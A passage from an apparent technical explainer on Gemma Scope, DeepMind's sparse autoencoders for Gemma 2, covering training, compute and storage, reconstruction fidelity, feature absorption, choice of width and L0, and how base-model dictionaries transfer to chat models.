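| Bandwidth for the threshold gradients | 0.001 |

Adam is a standard variant of gradient descent that normally averages recent gradients, which gives the updates momentum. Setting β₁ to 0 removes the momentum, so each update follows the current batch's gradient, and Adam uses past gradients only to adjust each parameter's step size according to how large they were.

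The gradual increase in the sparsity coefficient gives latents some time to learn useful directions before the full sparsity penalty applies. The increase lasts 10,000 steps. At 4,096 activations per step, that covers 41 million tokens, or half a per cent of an 8-billion-token run with almost 2 million steps.

After every update, the training code rescales each decoder direction to length 1. A latent's value then equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, so values can be compared between latents of the same SAE. Before each update, the code removes the part of the gradient that would only lengthen or shorten a direction, since the rescaling would undo that change.

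### Folding the scaling into the weights

During training, each SAE takes scaled activations and subtracts the decoder's bias from them before encoding. If users had to repeat both steps, they would need the right divisor for each of 2,000 SAEs, and a mistake would produce plausible but wrong results. Lieberum and colleagues therefore rewrote the parameters after training so that users need neither step.

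Let $C$ be the divisor and $x_{\text{raw}}$ the activation as it comes from the model. During training the SAE computes

$$f(x_{\text{raw}}) = \text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}\left(\frac{x_{\text{raw}}}{C} - b_{\text{dec}}\right) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x}_{\text{raw}} = C\,\big(W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x_{\text{raw}}) + b_{\text{dec}}\big)$$

Now define new biases and thresholds, leaving both matrices as they are:

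$$b'_{\text{enc}} = C\,b_{\text{enc}} - C\,W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = C\,b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta$$

The SAE that users download computes

$$f'(x_{\text{raw}}) = \text{JumpReLU}_{\theta'}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{raw}} + b'_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x}_{\text{raw}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f'(x_{\text{raw}}) + b'_{\text{dec}}$$

The two versions agree. Multiplying the expression inside the first JumpReLU by $C$ gives $W_{\text{enc}}x_{\text{raw}} - C\,W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}} + C\,b_{\text{enc}}$, which is the expression inside the second. Every score and every threshold is $C$ times larger, so the same latents pass, and their values are also $C$ times larger, so $f' = C f$. Substituting this into the last equation gives $C\,(W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}})$, the original reconstruction.

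For example, if $C$ were 100, a latent with a score of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.3 would have a score of 40 and a threshold of 30 in the released SAE. L0 and the reconstruction error at each token stay the same. But latent values are in the raw units of their site, so a value of 40 may be strong at one layer and weak at another. Researchers who compare strengths across layers have to correct for this.

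### How much computing it took

Lieberum and colleagues put the total compute for Gemma Scope at over 20 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In the announcement, they put the figure at about 15 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to generate the larger model's predictions, which the 9B model learned to imitate.

The two figures agree. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a fifth of its compute is about 6.3 × 10²² operations. Gemma 2 9B has 9.2 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens, so 15 per cent of its compute is about 6.7 × 10²² operations.

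Most of the compute must have gone into training the SAEs, because running Gemma 2 over the text takes far less. The same rule gives about 1.2 × 10²² operations for training one SAE per entry in the inventory. With nearly five sparsity settings each, the total is about 5.5 × 10²², close to the reported figure. This assumes that every entry has the same number of settings, which is only roughly true. A single pass of the 9B model over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, well under 1 per cent of the total.

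Width accounts for much of the training compute. A 1M SAE has 64 times as many latents as a 16K SAE and trained on four times as many tokens, so it took about 256 times the compute. A 1M SAE for the 9B model has 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model itself, but covers only one site at one layer. This is probably why the team trained the widest SAEs at only three layers.

A single SAE of more ordinary size is affordable. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors, handled one batch for a 131K SAE in 45 milliseconds. As arithmetic:

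$$\frac{8 \times 10^9 \text{ tokens}}{4{,}096 \text{ tokens per batch}} \approx 1.95 \text{ million batches}, \qquad 1.95 \times 10^6 \times 0.045 \text{ s} \approx 24 \text{ hours}$$

Training one sparse autoencoder takes about a day on eight chips. The 9B model has 126 combinations of layer and site, so the same chips would need over four months to cover them all at one width and one sparsity setting.

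To reach 45 milliseconds, Lieberum and colleagues gave each chip the whole batch and a share of the SAE's latents. The chips then mainly need to add up their partial reconstructions, which come to about 59 megabytes per step for a 131K SAE on the 9B model. If each chip instead had a full copy of the SAE and a share of the batch, the chips would have to combine their gradients for every parameter, about 3.8 gigabytes per step. Lieberum and colleagues split the latents for every SAE wider than 16K, and reached about half of the chips' theoretical speed in the 45-millisecond example. For the 16K SAEs, the calculation is so short that copying activations onto the chips takes longer, so splitting the batch works better.

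### Why the team stored 20 pebibytes

The team saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations to disk, where a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes (TiB), or about 1.1 million gigabytes. Activations take up far more room than the text they come from. Each number took 4 bytes, so for the residual stream of the 9B model, at one layer, the arithmetic is

$$8 \times 10^9 \text{ tokens} \times 3{,}584 \text{ numbers} \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} \approx 104 \text{ TiB}$$

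which matches the figure of about 100 TiB that Lieberum and colleagues give. The same text, at 2 bytes per token, would fit into 16 gigabytes. For all layers and sites of the 2B and 9B models, they put the total at about 17 PiB. The longer runs, the 27B model and a reserve of spare tokens make up the rest.

Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations because they calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They also wanted to be able to vary sparsity separately from other settings and retrain SAEs whenever they liked. One pass through Gemma 2 produces activations for every layer and site, but without storage, only the SAEs training at that moment can use them. A team that trains SAEs one after another, or retrains a few later, would have to run the model again each time. Per token, a full pass through the 9B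 model takes about three times as many operations as training a 131K SAE (about one and a half times if the pass stops at layer 20), and more than twenty times as many as training a 16K SAE.

They said that regenerating activations is better if disk space is limited, the disks are slow, or the exact settings for every SAE are known in advance. *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, regenerated activations because storage and reading speed were limited. Its language model fills a buffer with activations, the SAEs train on them in random order until half are used, and the model refills the buffer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training a relative of the transcoder, supports both methods, and its developers found stored activations much more efficient when training reuses them several times.

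### Reading the data fast enough

Once the activations were on disk, the difficulty was reading them back fast enough. A language model reads 2 bytes per token and then does billions of operations, so data supply is rarely a problem. An SAE needs much more data per token and does much less computation with it. One batch of 4,096 activations from the 9B model's residual stream is 59 megabytes, so at 45 milliseconds a batch the disks have to deliver about 1.2 GiB/s. Lieberum and colleagues say a single SAE requires more than 1 GiB/s. Training SAEs at five sparsity settings on one site as separate jobs would require five times that rate, even though all five use the same data.

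The team solved this by putting shared servers between the disks and the training jobs. A server reads activations from disk once, holds batches of them in memory, and sends them to every job training on the same layer and site. Several servers read different contiguous slices of a site's data in parallel. Each server continually replaces its oldest batches with new ones.

The jobs run at different speeds because wide SAEs take longer per batch and some jobs crash or temporarily lose their chips to other work. Each job therefore records which batches it has processed, and if it falls behind, the servers go through the data again and supply the ones it missed. As a result, different SAEs at the same site may see somewhat different data, in a different order. Lieberum and colleagues thought the gain in efficiency was well worth this, but it matters when comparing two SAEs latent by latent,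 because they may differ in more than their sparsity coefficient.

More recent research suggests that a team could now manage with much less storage. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) trained SAEs by replaying a smaller stock of activations several times, and every configuration it tested needed at most an eighth of the usual storage. If that held for Gemma 2, 20 PiB would shrink to 2.5 PiB or less. Storing each number in 2 bytes instead of 4 would halve the total. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) tested the 2-byte format on one layer of GPT-2 by retraining an SAE on the compressed activations and checking how many of the original latents came back. Some were lost, but changing just one value in a million by the smallest possible amount caused three-quarters as much loss. At least on this small model, most of the loss therefore came from disturbing the training data at all rather than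 from the lower precision.

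## How faithful and how clean the first dictionaries are

Because Gemma Scope offers each SAE at several sparsity levels, researchers can see how much accuracy they gain by allowing more active latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of the same width with a range of sparsity coefficients and plotted delta loss against L0. Lowering the coefficient lets more latents activate, so L0 rises and delta loss drops.

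### Fidelity at each level of sparsity

A delta loss is hard to judge without its L0. Suppose one SAE has an L0 of 50 and a delta loss of 0.10, and another has an L0 of 100 and a delta loss of 0.07 (all invented figures). The second may have a lower delta loss only because it was trained with a smaller sparsity coefficient. One design or width is better than another if its delta loss is lower at the same L0.

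Lieberum and colleagues computed these curves on about 2 million tokens of text similar to the training data. They covered layers spread through the 2B and 9B models and three layers of the 27B model, and published the delta losses only as charts. They report consistent performance that varies smoothly from layer to layer.

At a similar FVU, the residual-stream SAEs had a higher delta loss than the attention and MLP SAEs, probably because errors in the residual stream affect all later computation. Lieberum and colleagues note that replacing the residual stream with its average, a much cruder change, also does far more harm than replacing one sublayer's output with its average.

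Delta loss is a poor way to compare sites. An MLP SAE may have a small delta loss because it reconstructs well, or because the model barely depends on that one MLP. A researcher can tell which by replacing the MLP's output with its average and measuring how much the loss rises.

### What the reconstructions leave out

Part of an SAE's reconstruction error is predictable from the activation itself. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) concentrated on layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, where Gemma Scope has the most widths. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map $B$ to predict the error $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$. On tokens not used for fitting, the map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They take this to mean that there are large groups of directions that the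 SAE mostly fails to learn.

They then measured what remained unexplained after adding the predicted error back to the reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx)$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the activation's variance that the sum explains. At these two layers, the remainder stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider at the same L0. Wider SAEs had a smaller total error because the linearly predictable part shrank. If this pattern continues beyond the widths in Gemma Scope, widening alone will never remove the remainder, though allowing more active latents did reduce it.

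Engels and colleagues suspect that this remainder contains few features that an SAE could learn. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one 16K SAE at layer 20. The new SAE for the linear part had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. These are small differences from a single starting SAE, so they are weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind. Losing either part hurts the language model's performance, since adding either one back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

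They also found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations, even though the JumpReLU design was meant to fix shrinkage. An SAE that leaves something out will usually produce a shorter vector, whether or not a penalty pulls its feature strengths down. If the missing part is at right angles to the reconstruction, then by Pythagoras' theorem a reconstruction 90 per cent as long as the original leaves out 19 per cent of the original's squared length.

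### Position, subject matter and precision

An SAE's accuracy also depends on where in a text it is tested. Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction error by position for SAEs of width 131K at the middle layer of the 9B model. The error was close to zero on the first few tokens and then rose quickly. For attention SAEs, it kept rising, but very slowly after 100 tokens. For MLP SAEs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. For residual-stream SAEs, it rose more gradually and then levelled off.

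Their explanation is that attention is most useful when it has a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do more local work, such as recognising short phrases. Delta loss also seemed slightly lower at the start, but it was too noisy to show a clear effect. A test on prompts of only a few words can therefore make an SAE look better than it is. Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens of every passage for this reason.

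Delta loss also varies with the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs for the 2B and 9B models on separate parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources that differs from the SAEs' training data. Delta loss was lowest on DeepMind's mathematics dataset, possibly because its problems are formulaic. It was highest on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, probably because the SAEs were trained mainly on English text. The team did not test this explanation by training an SAE on multilingual text. A researcher studying how Gemma 2 handles Finnish should probably measure delta loss on Finnish text before relying on these SAEs.

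Lower numerical precision, however, made almost no difference. The team trained the SAEs with 32-bit numbers, then compared their curves with those produced when both the SAE and the language model used bfloat16, a 16-bit format. This matters most to people who insert many SAEs at once. A 131K residual-stream SAE for the 9B model takes up about 3.8 gigabytes at 32 bits, so one for each of the 42 layers would need about 158 gigabytes, or half that in bfloat16.

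Pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero so that it needs less compute to run, is riskier. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) removed up to half of Gemma 2 2B's weights and tested the existing SAEs on the altered model. SAEs at the middle layers degraded more than those at early or late layers. Choosing which weights to remove by size alone did more damage than methods that also account for the activations each weight multiplies.

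Gupte and colleagues support this with a mathematical limit on how much an SAE's error can grow:

$$\lVert x' - \hat{x}' \rVert \le \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert + (1 + L)\,\lVert x' - x \rVert$$

Here $x'$ is the activation after pruning, $\hat{x}'$ is its reconstruction, and $L$ caps how much the SAE's output can change for a given change in its input. But a JumpReLU latent can jump from zero to its threshold after an arbitrarily small change in its score, so no such $L$ exists. The limit therefore does not strictly apply to Gemma Scope, and the case for these SAEs rests on the experiments.

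### Why the transcoders did worse

At layers throughout the 2B model, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders had higher delta loss than sparse autoencoders at equal L0. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite on GPT-2 small.

Some disadvantage is to be expected. An MLP SAE receives the very vector it has to reproduce, whereas a transcoder has to work out that vector from the MLP's input. The GPT-2 result is arguably the more surprising of the two. Lieberum and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the reversal:

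- Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger models or newer designs. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, which multiply two intermediate results together, and GPT-2 does not.
- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- There may be a mistake in DeepMind's transcoders or in the SAEs that Dunefsky and colleagues used for comparison.
- Other details of training may favour SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and none of the usual methods for preventing dead latents, so their comparison took place in rather different conditions.

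The team did not test these explanations against each other. The result covers only fidelity, so a transcoder may still be the better choice for tracing circuits, even though it copies the model less accurately.

### From 16,000 to 524,000 latents

At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, researchers can compare SAEs of six widths, each twice the last, on the same residual stream. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately at a given L0 because they have more directions to choose from.

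Their latents also fire less often. Lieberum and colleagues counted how often each latent fired over about 20 million tokens at layer 20, using SAEs with an L0 of about 50. Most latents in the wider SAEs had lower frequencies. Some of this follows from the definition of L0. The average number of active latents is the sum of all their firing frequencies, so with $M$ latents the average frequency is $L_0/M$. For L0 = 50:

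$$\frac{50}{16{,}384} \approx \frac{1}{330}, \qquad \frac{50}{524{,}288} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}500}$$

The average latent in the widest of these SAEs therefore fires on one token in 10,500. To see it fire 20 times, a researcher needs about 210,000 tokens of ordinary text, unless they know what to search for.

A cluster of very frequent latents remained at every width. Earlier work had found such latents in TopK SAEs but not in Gated SAEs. They account for a disproportionate share of L0, the average number of latents active per token. One latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 1,000 latents that each fire on one token in 10,000. Latents that fire this often are also hard to match with any specific concept.

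The widest SAE may not be the best choice, because its extra latents do not necessarily represent new concepts. Suppose a model often represents "French" and "legal text" together. On a French contract, the sparsity penalty counts two active latents if the SAE has separate latents for these concepts, but only one if it has a latent for the combination. Training may therefore favour latents for common combinations over latents for rarer concepts that the dictionary lacks. Lieberum and colleagues thought this plausible, and said it was unclear whether it would make SAEs more or less useful.

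### When one concept has two latents

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the first letter of a word, a concept whose answer is easy to check. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for SAE latents that detected the same letter. They tested all the residual-stream SAEs with 16K and 65K latents.

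At layer 0, one 16K SAE had two latents for the letter L. Latent 7112 fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". This feature splitting is harmless because someone who wants to find every word beginning with L can identify both latents and combine them, and for some purposes the distinction is useful.

To detect splitting automatically, Chanin and colleagues trained a small classifier on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which is high only if it makes few false detections and misses few true cases. If an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For the letter L at layer 0, the second latent added about 0.08 and each further one less than 0.01. SAEs with a lower L0 split letters more often.

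### Feature absorption

Many first-letter latents had a more serious fault, which was that they didn't fire on some words starting with their letter. In a 16K SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short". The linear probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the information is present in the activation.

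Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" instead. It represents variants of that one word, but its direction also contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the one in latent 6510. Since it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 does on other S words, it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses this component. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while zeroing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085 before zeroing it, the effect disappeared. The specific latent had taken over the general latent's role on this word, which they call feature absorption.

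The reason is the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The activation for "sand" contains $s$, and the activation for "short" contains $s + w$. (The direction for "sand" itself is left out for simplicity.) A clean SAE and an absorbing SAE would handle them like this:

| | Clean SAE | Absorbing SAE |
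|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 reads | $s$ | $s - w$ |
| Latent 1 writes | $s$ | $s$ |
| Latent 2 reads | $w$ | $w$ |
| Latent 2 writes | $w$ | $w + s$ |
| Active on "sand" | latent 1 | latent 1 |
| Active on "short" | latents 1 and 2 | latent 2 |

In the absorbing SAE, latent 1's score on "short" is $(s - w)\cdot(s + w) = 1 - 1 = 0$, so it does not fire. Latent 2 has a score of 1 and adds $w + s$, which is the whole activation. Both SAEs reconstruct both words perfectly, but the absorbing one uses one fewer latent on "short". Because the training loss counts only reconstruction error and sparsity, the absorbing SAE gets a lower loss despite its fault.

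Chanin and colleagues prove this for an L1 penalty, with absorption that can range from none ($\delta = 0$) to complete ($\delta = 1$). If the specific concept appears with probability $p$ and the general one appears without it with probability $q$, the expected sparsity cost is

$$p(2 - \delta) + q$$

Every increase in absorption lowers the loss. Gemma Scope's L0 penalty, however, counts active latents regardless of how strongly they activate, so in the same setting the loss drops all at once, when latent 1 stops activating.

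They also trained a tiny SAE on artificial data with four known features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made one feature, present 5 per cent of the time, occur only together with another that was present 25 per cent of the time. The SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. By the formula above, full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty for this pair from 0.30 to 0.25. An SAE can therefore fail in this way even without the messiness of a real language model, when every feature is a straight line in activation space and the dictionary has room for all of them.

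### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter a probe identified correctly but for which none of the SAE's latents for that letter activated. They counted a word as a case of absorption only if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction partly matched the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe got right.

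The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested. Rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Width probably matters because absorption requires a specific latent to fire in place of a general one, and wide SAEs have many more latents for individual words. The rates varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. SAEs that the researchers trained on small Qwen and Llama models also showed absorption.

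The true rate is probably higher, because this measure misses cases where several latents share the role or where the general latent fires only weakly. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of the 2B model, because by about layer 18 attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers, and changing the original word's activation then has little effect.

First letters are an unusual concept, and absorption may affect a latent for a concept such as legal language more or less often. But the conditions for absorption are common, since any general concept with frequent special cases can lose some of them to more specific latents. The missing cases are hard to notice. The human-rater study of JumpReLU latents, for example, showed people text on which a latent fired, whereas absorption appears in text on which the latent should have fired but didn't.

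### Choosing a width and an L0

Making an SAE wider improves some qualities and worsens others. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained their own SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents at layer 12 of the 2B model. Reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved with width, but absorption got worse, and most SAE designs did worse on a test that removes unwanted associations. In that test, the researchers take a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, remove a fixed number of gender-related latents, and check whether the classifier improves. Most wider SAEs still did worse when the researchers varied that number.

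The main exception was Matryoshka training, which DeepMind later used in Gemma Scope 2. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), it also produced better latents despite poorer reconstruction. Researchers therefore still need to test the latents directly, even when the sparsity–fidelity curve is good.

The best L0 depends on the task:

| Task on Gemma 2 2B | L0 that worked best | Source |
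|---|---|---|
| Detecting a first letter with one latent, layers 0–12 | about 25–50 | Chanin and colleagues |
| The same task, layers 13–25 | about 50–100 | Chanin and colleagues |
| Making the model name a different first letter, layers 0–9 | about 75–150 | Chanin and colleagues |
| A reasonable compromise across many tests, layer 12 | 50–150 | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Changing one property without disturbing others, layer 12 | above 400 | Karvonen and colleagues |

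The last row includes tests such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. In the first-letter tasks, latents at a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those at a high L0 caught more words but also fired on the wrong ones. Individual results varied widely around the averages. Results for rare letters such as Z were best at the lowest L0, and an attempt to change a letter might work completely on one word and have no effect on another.

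A 16K or 65K SAE with an L0 of 50 to 150 is a sensible starting point for exploring what a model represents. Google's canonical SAEs mostly fit this description. A wider SAE makes sense when accurate reconstruction matters most, or when the concept is too specific to have its own latent in a narrow SAE. In the letter-changing experiment, the 16K SAEs worked better than the 65K ones.

No choice of width or L0 made a latent reliable enough to trust from its description alone. A researcher who wants to use a latent as a detector, for example of deceptive statements, needs labelled examples to measure how many true cases it misses. Checking which other latents fire on the missed cases may show which of them represent the concept there.

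## Using base-model dictionaries on chat models

Most people who use Gemma 2 use a chat model, which Google made by training a base model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. But almost all the SAEs in the 2024 release learned their dictionaries from base models, and the few exceptions are all for the 9B chat model. Anyone who wants to know why the 2B chat model refuses a request has to train a new SAE or use one trained only on the base model's activations.

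An SAE trained on a base model could fail on the chat version, because the extra training changes the model's weights. If that training also moved the directions that represent the model's features, the old dictionary would no longer match them.

### Tests on Mistral, Qwen and the first Gemma

Before Gemma Scope came out, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this on Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B in an Alignment Forum post, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. For each model, they trained one SAE on the base version and another on the chat version, using residual stream activations from a middle layer on text from the Pile. They then ran each SAE on the other version's activations.

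On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the two SAEs compared as follows:

| Text | SAE trained on | L0 | Variance explained | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| | base model | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| The model's replies | chat model | 168 | 54.4% | 0.30 |
| | base model | 190 | 49.7% | 0.33 |
| User prompts | chat model | 95 | 62.6% | −0.08 |
| | base model | 147 | 52.3% | 0.00 |

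The base SAE had nearly the same delta loss as the chat SAE on the Pile and on replies, though it needed more active latents. In this literature, "transfer" means that the base SAE does about as well as one trained on the chat model, not that either is accurate. Mistral's loss on its own replies was 0.16 without an SAE, and both SAEs roughly tripled it.

Transfer failed in two cases. The first was a group of activations, under 1 per cent of the total, that are far longer than the rest and occur mostly at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks. Kissane and colleagues left these out of the table above. Including them cut the variance that the base SAE explained on the Pile from 61 to 32 per cent. They fixed this by fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, less than 1 per cent of the 800 million used to train an SAE from scratch. With no activations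 left out, the fine-tuned SAE had a delta loss of 0.11, against 0.08 for the SAE trained from scratch, and a lower L0.

The other failure was Gemma 2B, where the base SAE raised the chat model's loss by about 7, compared with 0.06 for the chat SAE. Kissane and colleagues attributed this to the weights, which differed between the base and chat versions far more than is usual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024) found the same contrast between Gemma 2B and Mistral-7B, and concluded that transfer depends on the model and on how its developers fine-tuned it. The good result on Mistral therefore did not guarantee that transfer would work on Gemma 2, especially since it had failed on Gemma 2B, the closest relative.

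### DeepMind's test on Gemma 2 9B

Lieberum and colleagues ran the comparison on Gemma 2 9B with the chat SAEs from the release, which were trained on pretraining documents in chat formatting rather than on conversations. They sampled 1,024 replies from the chat model, using prompts from the instruction data for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier Google model. They then reconstructed the residual stream on those replies with both the base-model and the chat SAEs.

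In Lieberum and colleagues' charts, the base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did. The gap in FVU was wider, but the team still considered the base SAEs' reconstructions reasonable. Gemma 2 therefore behaves like Mistral and unlike the first Gemma. The team had no chat SAEs for the 2B model, but found that the 2B base SAEs also had a good FVU on the 2B chat model. They also tried rescaling the chat model's activations to the average length of the base model's, in case a difference in length was making the base SAEs perform worse. This lowered L0 but made the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity very slightly worse.

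The chat SAEs go no deeper than layer 31 of 42, so the test leaves out the last quarter of the model. This may matter because *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that base and chat SAEs gave nearly identical results at every layer tested except the deepest in Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

### Why an SAE can lower the loss on user prompts

When Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on the users' prompts instead of the replies, splicing in a base-model SAE sometimes made the chat model better at predicting the text. This is surprising because an SAE only discards information.

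The replies are a special case. The team sampled them at temperature 1.0, which means that each token $y$ came from the model's own probabilities $p$. Let $q$ be the probabilities after splicing in the SAE. On average, the delta loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log p(y) - \log q(y)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \ge 0$$

The quantity on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is never negative. No other set of probabilities predicts the model's own samples better than $p$, so any change the SAE makes to these probabilities raises the average loss.

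This guarantee doesn't apply to prompts, because people write them. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the later stages of training reward a chat model for good replies, not for predicting what the user will type. Its predictions on prompts can therefore be poor, and the SAE's errors can improve them by chance. For example, if the chat model gives the user's next word a probability of 10 per cent and the SAE's errors happen to raise that to 12 per cent, the loss on that word falls by about 0.18.

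With Mistral, the chat SAE lowered the loss on user prompts and the base SAE left it unchanged. This counts against the general explanation that a base SAE helps by removing what chat training added, thereby restoring some of the base model's skill at predicting ordinary text. A low or negative delta loss on user prompts is weak evidence of an SAE's quality, and FVU is the safer measure there.

### Old features reweighted, or new ones?

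The replies still leave a puzzle, because the base SAEs looked worse on FVU than on delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly reweights features the base model already had, and also adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. Suppose the activations of a chat model have 100 units of variance. Ninety come from old features, and both SAEs miss 15 of those. The other ten come from new chat features, which the chat SAE reconstructs and the base SAE misses. The chat SAE then has an FVU of 0.15 and the base SAE 0.25. But if later layers barely use the new features to predict the next token, the two delta losses will be almost equal. (All these figures are invented.)

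The team offered this as speculation, and later research supports both parts of it to some extent. For *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained their own SAEs on the base versions of six models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The base and chat models' activations differed substantially on 13 to 17 per cent of tokens. On these tokens, the SAE's error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models' activations, so the SAE was capturing part of what had changed. It did so partly through different latents, since between a tenth and a half of the latents active for either model on such a token were active for both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate and does not need to create new ones.

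This is good evidence that chat training reweights existing features, but weaker evidence that it does little else. A base SAE can describe a chat model only with the latents it already has. If chat training adds a new direction, the SAE will approximate it with those latents or leave it in its reconstruction error, so the direction won't show up as a new feature.

A crosscoder can find new features more directly. It is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, with a separate direction in each model for every latent. A latent whose base-model direction has shrunk to zero seems to belong only to the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard design, with an L1 penalty, produced 3,176 latents that looked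 specific to the chat model, but most of them were not. In some cases the penalty had shrunk a weak but real base-model direction to zero, and in others the base model had the same concept but the crosscoder represented it there with different latents.

A crosscoder that used BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty found fewer chat-only latents, but most of these passed the team's tests. They included latents for false information, personal questions to the model, and several triggers of refusal. So chat training seems to add some concepts to Gemma 2, including ones that safety researchers care about, but fewer than the L1 crosscoder suggested.

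### What good reconstruction can miss

An SAE can reconstruct a chat model's activations well and still have no latent for a concept that matters in chat. One reason is that the usual measures are averages over tokens. Suppose one token in a 300-token reply decides whether the model refuses, and the SAE's error raises the loss on that token by 1. The average loss rises by only about 0.003, which is too small to notice. An SAE can also reconstruct a concept's direction well by combining many latents that each have little to do with the concept. A researcher who reads the latents one by one then won't find it.

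*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), a follow-up by Kissane's group, shows this on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The test case was the "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Earlier research had shown that this direction affects whether a model refuses, so a good dictionary ought to represent it. The group trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On conversations, the LMSYS SAE did only moderately better on the standard measures, explaining 81 per cent of the variance against 75 per cent for the Pile SAE.

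The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. Approximating it better than a single latent from the conversation SAE took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE. The conversation SAE's latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the Pile SAE's three most relevant latents fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The group's explanation is that harmful instructions are rare on the web, so there is little benefit in using one of an SAE's 32,768 latents to represent them.

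The follow-up also trained SAEs on the *base* model with both kinds of text. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the training text mattered more than the model for this purpose. Galichin and colleagues found a similar pattern. Switching from web text to conversations raised their base SAEs' FVU by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base to the chat model raised it by only another 2 or 3. The refusal study alone would be weak evidence, because it covers one small model with one SAE per condition.

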